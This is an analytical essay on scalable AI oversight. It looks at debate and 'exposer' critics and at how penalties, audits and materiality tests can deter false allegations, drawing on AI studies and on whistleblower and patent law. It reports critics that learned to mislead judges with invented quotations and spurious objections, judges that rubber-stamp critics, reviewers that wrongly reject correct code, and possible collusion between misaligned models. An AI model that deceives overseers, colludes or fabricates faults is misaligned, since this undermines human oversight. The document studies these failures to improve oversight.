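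Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a similar experiment that other researchers ran at about the same time, using smaller models and easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues think the results may differ partly because the other team's model could already solve most of the problems, which led that team to restrict the model's reasoning. In both experiments, the critic improved the solver while misleading the judge about some answers.

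### Does the critic need training at all?

Researchers can also study critics without training them. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used best-of-N, which takes less compute than training. This method generates many attempts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then compared the results of using an ordinary critique with those of using the most persuasive of ten. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than the judges.

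On programming problems and formal proofs, choosing solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but replacing an ordinary critique with the best of ten made almost no difference on average. Arcadia Alignment regards whether choosing better critiques helps as an open question, because its main experiment used only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stricter.

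This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that both had to be trained. The most likely explanation is that their solver faced much more pressure in training. Over thousands of rounds of training, a solver can find tricks that an ordinary critic can't answer, which it can't do by just choosing the best of several attempts, so the critic has to adapt as well. If so, an overseer could start with an untrained exposer and train it only when the advisers learn to get around it.

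Selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually when the stronger critic worked out a case where the solution failed. In one example from Arcadia Alignment, the solver proposed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critic tried several small networks and could not find one where the formula failed, which left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The judge's confidence fell to zero after a stronger critic considered a network with a centre and two points and said that the formula gave 6 steps when the correct average was 4.

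The formula does fail in that case, but the stronger critic's number is also wrong. Reaching the first point takes one step, and getting from there to the other point takes four more on average, so the right answer is 5. The critique won with a false claim that supported the correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of oversight check whether judges reach the right verdict, and far fewer check whether they reject an answer because of its real flaw. In this example, an overseer who rewarded exposures would have rewarded the wrong fact even though the verdict was correct.

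The group also found that false objections can discredit true ones. To save money, it turned off the critic's private reasoning, so the critic often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious. Letting exposers think privately before making an allegation should therefore help honest exposers as well as the overseer.

### Critics that may agree

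Elasky and colleagues let the critic read the solver's answer and decide whether to agree or disagree, and it could do well either way. They gave the models instructions but did not train them. They compared this setup with one in which the solver defended its own answer and there was no critic.

The main score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and had no significant effect in the other two. One of the gains fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

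In a discussion of a later update, another researcher objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even if that judge is guessing. Elasky and colleagues therefore also calculated the gain in plain accuracy, which was smaller but still substantial in the same three pairings. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the answer itself when it reached a correct verdict.

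| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 7.6 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 10.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 10.9 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 1.3 | 82% | 31% |
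| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.6 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only in the pairings where the judge kept checking answers after the critic spoke. In the others, the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Those critics were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain by listening. Five pairings are too few to tell whether the judge's checking, the critic's accuracy or the models' general ability explains the difference.

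Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only that message agreed with judges who saw the whole debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. If this carries over to omissions, an overseer could hear one allegation from the exposer and then check it, without further rounds of argument. But a reply did help DeepMind's weak judge, whose critic had learned to bluff, so replies may be more useful when the critic can gain by lying.

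The update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), makes the claim about checking less convincing. In the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check the solution for itself. The checking rates in the table come only from correct verdicts, so they don't show what judges did when a critic misled them.

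The update also added mathematics problems. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate, compared with 0.682 after hearing the solver defend its answer. But a judge that saw only the answer scored 0.750, so the critic had only undone the harm caused by the solver's defense.

When these critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers instead of inventing objections to correct ones. DeepMind's critic learned to do the opposite, and the obvious difference is that Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree without penalty. An overseer might get fewer false allegations by also rewarding an exposer for correctly reporting that it found no omission. But an exposer could then try to earn that reward by reporting "none found" without looking.

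### Rejecting work that is correct

Asking a model for criticism can lead it to find fault with correct work, even without a reward. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), five models judged whether short programs met written requirements. The researchers had a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks. Sometimes they asked only for a yes or no, and sometimes they also asked the model to explain and fix any fault.

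GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs in one collection when it gave only a yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any faults. In a larger collection, its wrongful rejections rose from 184 to 451. The longer instructions also led it to accept fewer faulty programs, but it had accepted only 19 of those to begin with. It therefore avoided at most 19 wrong acceptances while making 267 more wrong rejections.

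The effect was smaller in other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrongful rejections in the first collection rose from 26% to 36%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 26% to 34%. One open model became less likely to reject correct programs in that collection when it had to explain its answer, but more likely when it also had to suggest a fix. Newer models have overtaken all five, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current reviewers. The direction of the change is more informative, because an exposer that must submit an allegation is in a similar position to a reviewer that must suggest a fix.

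In nearly half of the 4,190 wrongful rejections that Jin and Chen classified, the model alleged an error in the program's logic, often without giving an example of the program failing. In another 14%, it relied on requirements that the task had never stated. An exposer could similarly complain that the report on the component omits a vibration test, even though nobody asked for one and no such test exists. The complaint would sound reasonable to anyone who hadn't read the original request.

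### Noticing what is absent

Critics also have to notice an omission before they can report it, and language models are surprisingly bad at this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. In some pairs, the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in others it added or altered one. The researchers gave AI judges the consultation transcript and measured how often the judges scored the flawed note below the clean one. A judge guessing at random would do so half the time.

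Across eight designs, the judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time with added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of the time with omissions. Their results on omissions were little better than chance, even though they had the full record. Physicians in a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI reviewers.

Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped it find omissions in individual notes. Rewording the question, taking several votes and automatically improving the instructions did not make the judges useful for this. One version of the listing method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, and a cheaper version flagged 37% and 6.2%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, but the results suggest that listing and checking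 facts is a better task for an exposer than saying whether anything is missing. In the component example, the exposer would list every entry in the test log and mark which ones appear in the report.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines the same problem in sets of acceptable answers written by language models. Over successive rounds, reviewers removed answers that didn't belong, but omissions persisted, because a reviewer can reject an answer by looking at it but has to think of a missing one before adding it. A reviewer who knows the correct total can at least tell that something is missing, so it helps to ask how many tests there were.

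Judges also differ in how they interpret omissions. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had eight models check statements against a list of findings from a chest X-ray. Some statements said that a condition was absent, such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs), when the list did not mention that condition. When the condition was absent according to the patient's report, one model accepted only 1% of these statements and another accepted 97%.

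How the judge treats silence could affect what an exposer learns. The exposer has to produce the failed tests if the judge takes silence as proof that there were none, but it may win by pointing to meaningless gaps if the judge treats every silence as suspicious. Vosoughi and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a model to write the lists. Recording unmentioned findings as absent raised the benefit of training from 3.8 to 6.0 points as measured by the judge used in training, but lowered it from 7.0 to 3.1 points as measured by an independent judge. Developers who train an exposer should therefore test it with a judge that was not used in training.

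### Does it matter whether the critic is honest?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They want the critic to attack that answer as hard as it can, whether or not the answer is right. Even if the critic lies, they would consider the debate to be working as long as the solver learns to give good answers.

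A dishonest critic is tolerable in training only while the judge finds real objections more convincing than invented ones. Suppose the judge upholds a real objection 90% of the time and an invented one 40% of the time, and the critic invents an objection whenever it has no real one. An adviser whose report leaves out failed tests wins 10% of its debates, while one that reports everything wins 60%. The honest adviser still loses many debates to invented objections, but training strongly favours a complete report. If the critic improves until the judge upholds its inventions 90% of the time too, both advisers win 10% of their debates and training no longer favours a complete report.

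One of DeepMind's tests supports this view. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead a weakened judge to the wrong conclusion. The critic kept fabricating errors throughout training, and the judge accepted them. The solver still learned to ignore its instructions, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as it did without those instructions.

When an overseer uses the exchange to make an actual decision rather than to train an adviser, a false allegation can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the adviser has honestly reported four passes and one failure, which makes the component 80% likely to be sound. The exposer invents another failed test, and the overseer believes it. The odds that the component is sound fall from 4:1 to even, and the overseer rejects it. The same lie, repeated over thousands of training debates, might have taught future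 advisers to write better reports, but that doesn't help with this decision. With the success rates above, the overseer would wrongly uphold an allegation against 40% of complete reports.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that developers who want to catch misbehaviour after training could sometimes run the full debate on a model's work. The critic's words would matter then, because a critic that had learned to bluff would raise false alarms about good work, and people might start ignoring its warnings. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also note that two models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, in which case the critic might not report serious faults.

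Even if developers discard the critiques, the critic's training could affect the model they keep. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver and the critic were the same model with different instructions, so the model that developers would keep had also practised inventing quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope debate will prevent bad habits learned in training from spreading to other behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether the critic's habits spread. Using separate models would reduce that risk but would need twice the memory. It would also let developers train the exposer for honesty without weakening the pressure on the adviser to give good answers.

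## What penalty makes a false allegation unprofitable?

DeepMind's critic risked nothing by inventing quotations, because an invented quotation that failed scored no worse than an honest concession. A penalty for each rejected allegation would change that, but it would also punish an exposer who told the truth and failed to convince the overseer.

Suppose the exposer gains a reward R if the overseer upholds its allegation and loses a penalty P if the overseer rejects it. The overseer's false-accept rate, a, is the share of false allegations it upholds, and its false-reject rate, b, is the share of true ones it rejects. We ignore effort for now.

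An accuser who makes a knowingly false allegation gains R with probability a and loses P with probability 1 − a, so they lose on average if P is above aR/(1 − a). An accuser who makes a true allegation gains R with probability 1 − b and loses P with probability b, so they still gain on average if P is below (1 − b)R/b. A penalty can make false allegations unprofitable while keeping true ones profitable only if a/(1 − a) is less than (1 − b)/b. This simplifies to a + b < 1, meaning the overseer has to uphold true allegations more often than false ones. The table gives three cases with a reward of 10.

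| False-accept rate (a) | False-reject rate (b) | A lie loses money if P is above | The truth pays if P is below | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23.3 | 2.5 to 23.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 15 | 23.3 | 15 to 23.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 | 10 | None |

In the last case, the overseer believes lies more often than the truth, so the exposer does better by lying whatever the penalty is. An overseer who decided by tossing a coin would have a + b = 1, and no penalty would work then either.

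In the middle case, a penalty of 20 makes a lie lose 2 on average, but a true allegation then earns an average of only 1, compared with 7 without a penalty. An exposer who would have to spend more than 1 to find the omission won't look for it. The overseer can fix this by multiplying both the reward and the penalty by ten, which keeps lies unprofitable and raises the average profit on a true allegation to 10.

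In a debate, an upheld allegation may also win the verdict reward. Suppose the verdict is worth 90 to an exposer who otherwise expects to lose, and the overseer has the error rates in the first row. An exposer whose lie would reverse the verdict stands to gain 100, so deterring the lie takes a penalty above 25. But an exposer who has found only one of the component's two failed tests stands to gain just 10, because the overseer will approve the component anyway, and any penalty above 23.3 would deter it from reporting the test. No fixed penalty can deter the lie without also deterring the true report. The overseer would do better to match each penalty to what the exposer stood to gain, setting it at 100 for the lie and 10 for the failed test if it rejects them.

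### How a penalty silences honest exposers

An exposer often doesn't know whether its allegation is true. Suppose it has found a failed test in the log but thinks there is a 40% chance that the rig lost power, which would make the result meaningless. If the overseer always discovers the truth, an exposer with confidence p, facing a reward R and a penalty P, earns pR − (1 − p)P on average, so it should speak only if p is above P/(P + R). With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10, it needs to be more than 50% sure. It is 60% sure, so it reports the test. With a penalty of 20, it needs to be more than 67% sure, so it stays silent even though the failure is probably real.

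*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for tests of language models. Most such tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper recommends telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. The instructions should state the threshold, because how cautious the model should be depends on the penalty. An exposer's instructions would need to state its penalty for the same reason.

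When the overseer makes mistakes, the exposer also has to consider whether the overseer will believe its allegation. The allegation succeeds with probability p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, so the confidence the exposer needs is (P/(P + R) − a)/(1 − a − b). The table shows this confidence for a reward of 10.

| Penalty | Overseer never errs | a = 0.2, b = 0.3 | a = 0.6, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 27% | Any, even 0% |
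| 10 | 50% | 60% | Any, even 0% |
| 15 | 60% | 80% | Anything above 0% |
| 20 | 67% | 93% | 67% |
| 25 | 71% | Never pays | Never pays |

So fewer penalties work well than it first appeared. In the first row of the earlier table, a penalty of 20 deters liars and still rewards exposers who are certain, but it makes alleging unprofitable for anyone less than 93% sure. In the last column, exposers go from alleging everything to alleging nothing as the penalty rises from 15 to 23.3. An overseer would need to know its own error rates very well to choose a sensible penalty between those two.

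How sure the exposer should be before making an allegation depends on what mistakes cost the overseer. Suppose learning of a real omission is worth $200 to the overseer and investigating a false allegation costs $50. The overseer wants to hear any allegation that is more than 20% likely to be true. If the overseer never misjudges an allegation, the right penalty is a quarter of the reward. A penalty equal to the reward would silence every exposer who is between 20% and 50% sure. Rodrigues (2022), in *Optimizing Whistleblowing*, argues that legislators and scholars have overlooked the question of how many meritless claims are worth tolerating, and that whistleblower programmes risk deterring too much or too little as a result.

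Language models seem to respond to such thresholds, though perhaps too strongly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, an open model, declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But it gave its own confidence too little weight and was moderately too cautious. One extra point of confidence made up for only about 0.66 points of threshold. An exposer like that would stop making allegations sooner than the table suggests. The experiment set the threshold through instructions, though, and a model trained with an actual penalty might behave differently.

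The overseer can protect unsure exposers by applying the penalty only to allegations, not to questions. An exposer who suspects that a power cut made the test fail could ask the other adviser why it failed before deciding whether to allege an omission.

### What whistleblower theory adds

Economists have worked out much of this for employees who report their employers. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models a firm that decides whether to break the law and an employee who sees what it did and can accuse it in court, truthfully or not. If the court convicts the firm, the employee gets a reward. If the court acquits, the employee is penalized for making a false claim. The court sometimes convicts innocent firms and acquits guilty ones. The firm corresponds to the omitting adviser, the employee to the exposer, and the court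 to the overseer.

The outcome depends on the ratio of the sanction to the reward. If the ratio is below the odds of winning a false case, a/(1 − a), the employee always sues. If it is above the odds of winning a true case, (1 − b)/b, the employee never sues, and the firm always breaks the law. Between these limits, which are the same as before, the employee sues only guilty firms. Because the limits apply to the ratio, a larger reward needs a tougher sanction. Buccirossi and colleagues assume that the court is wrong less than half the time in each direction, in which case a sanction equal to the reward always falls between the limits.

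Matching the sanction to the reward is hard when rewards are large. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and one group recently shared about $12 million. If courts upheld 20% of false claims, deterring a liar who hoped for that much would take a sanction of at least $3 million, which few employees could pay. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore think that such programmes need criminal penalties. Developers don't have this problem when they train an exposer, because they can make its score as negative as they like.

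The model also shows how false allegations weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose a convicted firm pays 100, and the court convicts 20% of innocent firms and acquits 30% of guilty ones. If the employee sues only guilty firms, breaking the law costs a firm 70 on average. If the employee always sues, an honest firm also expects to pay 20, so breaking the law costs only 50 more than obeying it. With the same penalty and error rates, an adviser that could gain 60 by hiding evidence would disclose it if exposers alleged only real omissions, but hide it if they always alleged omissions. If the two error rates added up to 1 and exposers always made allegations, an honest adviser would expect the same penalty as a dishonest one.

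Responding to false allegations with a stricter standard of proof changes which penalties work. Suppose the overseer starts to require the original log entry for every alleged failure. Its false-accept rate drops from 20% to 5%, but its false-reject rate rises from 30% to 60% because honest exposers can't always obtain the entry. With a reward of 10, the penalties that work are now between about 0.5 and 6.7. A penalty of 10, which worked before, would deter even exposers who are certain. The overseer should therefore lower the penalty when it raises the standard.

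Courts may also choose to demand stronger evidence when a witness stands to gain. Buccirossi and colleagues think worry about this was one reason officials in the US Justice Department's antitrust division opposed rewards for reporting cartels. An AI overseer might similarly become more sceptical if it knows the exposer earns money from its allegations.

Greater court accuracy is the only policy in the model that is sure to help, because it reduces both kinds of error. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that countries with imprecise courts shouldn't offer these rewards. FREE Policy Briefs' *Rewarding Whistleblowers to Fight Corruption?* (2017) extends the warning to courts that are corrupt or under political pressure. The AI counterpart is an overseer like the small Gemma judge that was right less than half the time after a debate. Paying exposers to argue before such a judge would be a mistake,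 whatever the penalty for false allegations.

### Separating a failed allegation from a lie

Acquitting a firm doesn't prove that the employee who accused it lied. In an extended version of the model, a separate trial decides whether the employee fabricated the claim, and the employee is sanctioned only if convicted. This seems to me the most useful idea for AI exposers, because it protects those who make honest mistakes.

 

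An overseer could penalise a rejected allegation only if a second check finds that the exposer made it up. Suppose that check catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly condemns 10% of honest exposers. In the hardest of the three cases, the overseer upholds 60% of false allegations and rejects 50% of true ones, so a penalty for every rejected allegation can't deter lies without also deterring true allegations. With a reward of 10 and the second check, a false allegation loses money on average if the penalty for fabrication is above 18.75, and a true one still makes money if the penalty is below 100. The second check has to be much better than the overseer at recognising lies, which probably means that somebody has to read the whole log.

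The omitting adviser might also pay the exposer to keep quiet. Buccirossi and colleagues consider an employee who reports to guilty managers first and accepts a bribe from them. The firm will pay up to the fine it expects, so the employee goes to court only if the reward is larger than the fine. That conflicts with the remedy for staged omissions, which was to fine the omitting adviser more than the exposer receives. If the two advisers can pay each other, no combination of reward and fine prevents both bribery and staged omissions, so developers have to stop the advisers from trading.

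### How often do people make false reports?

US whistleblower programmes pay large rewards and have not obviously attracted many deliberately false allegations, though nobody seems to have counted them. According to FREE Policy Briefs, only a few anecdotal cases of malicious reporting are known.

The best evidence on what higher rewards do comes from the False Claims Act, which lets people sue companies that defraud the US government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied 5,138 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court rulings had made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country, so the researchers could compare courts there with courts elsewhere.

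Higher rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits, but the average quality of cases does not appear to have fallen, as it should have if the extra suits had mostly been baseless. The government investigated for 36.5% longer, the share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%.

That is reassuring about rewards, but it is little evidence about lying. Fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement, which Dey and colleagues take to mean that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. A failed suit may come from a liar, from an employee who misunderstood the accounts, or from one who was right but couldn't prove it. A lie that succeeded would count as a good case. The data also leave out about 2,500 suits from the period because courts had kept them sealed.

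The SEC's figures are no better for this purpose. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. It also reports that the agency barred five people for repeatedly filing frivolous award claims, but not how many tips were knowingly false. *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, tallies such bars under a headline figure of 0.0027%. Those bars punish people for claiming awards they had no connection to, so they can't measure how many tips were false.

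AI exposers would also face different risks from human whistleblowers. More than a third of the employees who sued under the False Claims Act said their firm had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. The threat of losing a job deters liars as well as honest people, and lying under oath is a crime. An AI exposer can make thousands of allegations and risk only the penalty in its reward.

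### Penalties in AI training

Developers have tried several ways to penalize a critic for false criticism. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and to list their flaws. At first the reward depended only on how close the grade was to an expert's, so the model could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and making up the flaws.

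To stop the grader from inventing flaws, the researchers trained another model on experts' ratings to score whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the grader's reward by that score, so a correct grade supported by imaginary flaws could earn nothing. The average score of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the same model was used both to train the grader and to measure its improvement, so the grader may have partly learned to get higher scores without writing better analyses.

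Shao and colleagues withhold a reward instead of imposing a fine. This works for a grader, which can always earn the full reward by grading honestly, even when the proof is sound. An exposer with nothing true to report already earns zero by staying silent, so withholding the reward wouldn't stop it from lying. Deterring it requires either a fine or a reward for correctly reporting that nothing is missing.

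Other developers do use negative scores. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests, giving it +1 for a correct yes or no and −1 for a wrong one. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to score another model's attempts to detect sarcasm in posts that combine images and text. The critic gains 1 minus the score it gave if the attempt is wrong, and loses that amount if the attempt is right. Marking an attempt down therefore raises the critic's expected reward only if the critic is more than 50% sure that the attempt is wrong. The critic is also rewarded for written feedback, but only if another model improves its answer after reading it.

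The listener can be trained too. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study models that give up correct answers when criticised. After criticism, even the large model Qwen3-max switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 7% of biomedical questions, and from wrong to right on fewer than 5%. The researchers trained smaller models with a reward that depends on the answers both before and after the criticism.

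| Answer before criticism | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

The penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one is as large as the reward for changing a wrong answer to a right one. But a model that abandons a right answer also loses the 0.6 it would have received for keeping it, so the reward favours caution. If exactly one of the old and new answers is right, switching increases the expected reward only when the model is more than 59% confident in the new one.

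The full method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy after criticism from 45.4% to 55.6%, averaged over three sets of science questions. Rewarding only the final answer achieved almost nothing, because helpful and harmful changes increased together. The four-way reward and heavier weight on the response to criticism raised helpful changes from 2.8% to 8.1% of questions and cut harmful ones from 2.7% to 1.7%. A final step, in which another model settles the answer, then raised helpful changes to 13.5% and harmful ones to 4.6%.

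A penalty of 0.1 for staying wrong produced more corrections than no penalty, but at 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers. A heavy penalty for missing an omission might similarly lead an exposer to allege omissions everywhere.

For exposure rewards, this method is mainly useful for lowering the overseer's false-accept rate. The same four-way scheme could also base an exposer's reward on whether its allegation corrected the overseer's decision or made it wrong. Both uses require knowing the right answer, so that the decision can be checked before and after the criticism. This is why Xu and colleagues kept to closed questions, such as multiple choice. An overseer deciding about a new component has no known right answer to check against.

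Developers can try to train a model on cases with known answers so that it can judge new ones. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model with access to the reference answer judges each alleged error in a flawed solution five times, and the error counts as substantial if at least three judgements agree. Those labels then train a validator to recognise invented and minor errors by itself. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names a requirement that an answer probably fails, an external validator checks whether it does, and the result is used to train both the critic and the model that wrote the answer. An overseer could use this kind of validator to decide when to penalise an exposer.

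### Catching the lies that the overseer believes

A penalty for rejected allegations doesn't punish lies that the overseer upholds. To punish those, somebody has to recheck some upheld allegations more thoroughly. Suppose the overseer audits half of them, the audit always finds the truth, and an exposer caught lying returns the reward and pays the penalty. The effective false-accept rate then falls from 60% to 30%. In the case where no penalty worked, any penalty between 4.3 and 10 now does. Auditing just over one in six upheld allegations would be enough for a narrow range of penalties to work.

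The penalty must be larger when audits are rarer. If the overseer believes every lie and audits one upheld allegation in twenty, the penalty has to be above 190 to make lying unprofitable. The audits should be random, because an exposer that could predict them would lie only when no audit was coming. The overseer could also audit some of the allegations it rejected and reward the honest exposers among them, which would reduce the risk that a large penalty poses to honest exposers.

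Audits can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programs that earned a reward in training by passing one set of tests but failed a stricter set. Of 2,821 such programs, closer inspection confirmed that only about 48% were wrong. In other cases, the stricter test was defective or the program had run out of time. An overseer that fined an exposer whenever a stricter check disagreed with the first ruling could punish many honest exposers.

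Penalizing an exposer after an audit also requires a record of who made the allegation. This is easy during training, but an adviser in use may be one of many copies that each handle a single case, so the record has to follow the model or the company that runs it. A long record also makes it possible to punish an exposer by ignoring its future allegations. The SEC, for example, can permanently bar anyone who files three frivolous award claims. An exposer that earns 4 on average from each true allegation and expects to make ten more would lose 40 if banned, but a company that can return under another name loses nothing. If exposers stake deposits in advance, nobody has to collect a penalty from one that has disappeared.

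The most serious objection is that the false-accept rate isn't fixed. The calculations above treat it as a property of the overseer, but it also depends on how persuasive the exposer is, and training makes exposers more persuasive. In the earlier example, where the judge upheld 90% of real objections and 40% of invented ones, any penalty between 6.7 and 90 works for a reward of 10. Once the critic is persuasive enough that the judge also upholds 90% of its invented objections, a + b equals 1 and no penalty works.

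An exposer can profit from false allegations without getting better at lying, by choosing the kind the overseer is most likely to believe. Suppose it knows ten kinds, and the overseer believes nine of them 10% of the time and the tenth 90% of the time. If the exposer used all ten equally, the average false-accept rate would be 18%, and any penalty above 2.2 would deter it. But it will use only the tenth kind, which takes a penalty above 90 to deter. If the overseer also rejects 30% of true allegations, a penalty that large makes those unprofitable too, so honest exposers will stay silent.

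A penalty could even encourage lies that the judge misses, since the exposer learns to drop the lies that get caught and keep the rest. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a judge's blind spots is considerably easier to learn than convincing it of the truth, so a penalized exposer may well find a kind of lie the judge misses before it becomes more honest.

Developers can estimate the overseer's false-accept rate directly by planting reports they know to be complete among the ones the exposer sees, then measuring the share of allegations against them that the overseer upholds. They can estimate the false-reject rate in the same way by planting omissions. They would have to keep measuring both rates as training goes on, and measure them separately for the kinds of allegation that succeed most often. If the two rates for any common kind of allegation add up to nearly 1, a larger penalty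 won't help, and the overseer needs better access to the evidence before the exposer trains any further.

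## How can the importance of an omission be kept from being exaggerated?

An audit that catches every invented omission will still miss an exaggerated one. Suppose the component passed four of its five tests, and the adviser arguing for approval reported the passes but left out the failure. The exposer reveals the failure and calls it decisive. An auditor can confirm from the log that the component failed the test and that the exposer quoted the result correctly. But the failure only lowers the probability that the component is sound from 94% to 80%. If the exposer persuades the overseer that the probability is 40%, the overseer rejects a component it should have approved, and nothing in the log shows that the exposer exaggerated.

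Penalties for false allegations do little to stop an exposer from exaggerating an omission's importance. A checker can look up whether evidence was left out, but judging how much it mattered means working out what a sensible overseer would have concluded had it been included, which is not on record. The exaggeration may also not be deliberate, in which case a second check for deliberate fabrication would clear the exposer. Exaggerating can also earn the exposer a larger reward for the exposure and improve its chance of winning the verdict.

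### Three tests of materiality

An overseer can't call a claim exaggerated without some standard of importance. There are three main candidates:

- The reasonable-overseer test counts an omission as material if a reasonable overseer would probably want to know about it before deciding.
- The belief test counts it if learning of it would change the overseer's probability by at least a set amount, such as 10 percentage points.
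- The decision test counts it only if the overseer would have decided differently. Lawyers call this but-for materiality.

The table applies them to the original component, which passed three tests and failed two. The overseer has seen only the passes and puts the probability that the component is sound at 8/9.

| Omitted evidence | Would a reasonable overseer want it? | Change in probability | Material at 10 points? | Does the decision change? |
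|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | Yes | −22 points | Yes | No |
| Both failures | Yes | −56 points | Yes | Yes |
| A fourth pass, if there had been one | Probably | +5 points | No | No |
| An irrelevant calibration certificate | Arguable | 0 | No | No |

The reasonable-overseer test leaves the most room for exaggeration, because an exposer can argue that a careful overseer would want to see almost anything. The belief test is more exact, but its result depends on what the overseer already believed. After seven passes, the same failure would lower the overseer's probability only from 99.2% to 97.0%, and would no longer count as material.

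The result of the decision test depends on what the overseer compares. Adding either failure to the adviser's report doesn't change the decision, because the overseer still approves at 2/3, but removing either one from the full record changes it from rejection at 1/3 to approval at 2/3. An adviser who hid both failures could therefore argue that reporting either one alone would have made no difference. The overseer can prevent this by judging all the omissions together.

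### How patent law came to reward accusations

US patent law has for decades rewarded people for exposing omissions. The courts moved from a reasonable-overseer test to a decision test because they thought the accusations had become excessive. A patent applicant has to persuade an examiner at the Patent and Trademark Office that an invention is new and not obvious. Nobody argues the other side, so the applicant must disclose any relevant prior art it knows of, meaning earlier inventions or publications.

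If a patent applicant later sues a company for infringement, the company can escape liability by proving that the applicant withheld material prior art to deceive the examiner, which lawyers call inequitable conduct. Johnson (2017), in *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense*, explains that the whole patent then can't be enforced, in this lawsuit or any other, and that the damage can spread to related patents. The applicant corresponds to the omitting adviser, the examiner to the overseer who heard the original report, and the accused company to the exposer. The company's reward is avoiding whatever it would otherwise have had to pay, and a court decides whether it has earned that reward.

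The defence grew out of three Supreme Court cases, decided between 1933 and 1945, that involved blatant fraud. Swanson's *The Exergen and Therasense effects* recounts one in which lawyers facing resistance from the patent office wrote an article calling the device "revolutionary" and had an expert sign and publish it.

By the 1980s, an accuser had to prove much less. Courts had adopted a 1977 patent office rule under which prior art was material if a reasonable examiner would probably have considered it important. They also used a sliding scale, on which strong evidence of importance made up for weak evidence of deceit, so exaggerating the importance of the prior art also made the applicant look more dishonest.

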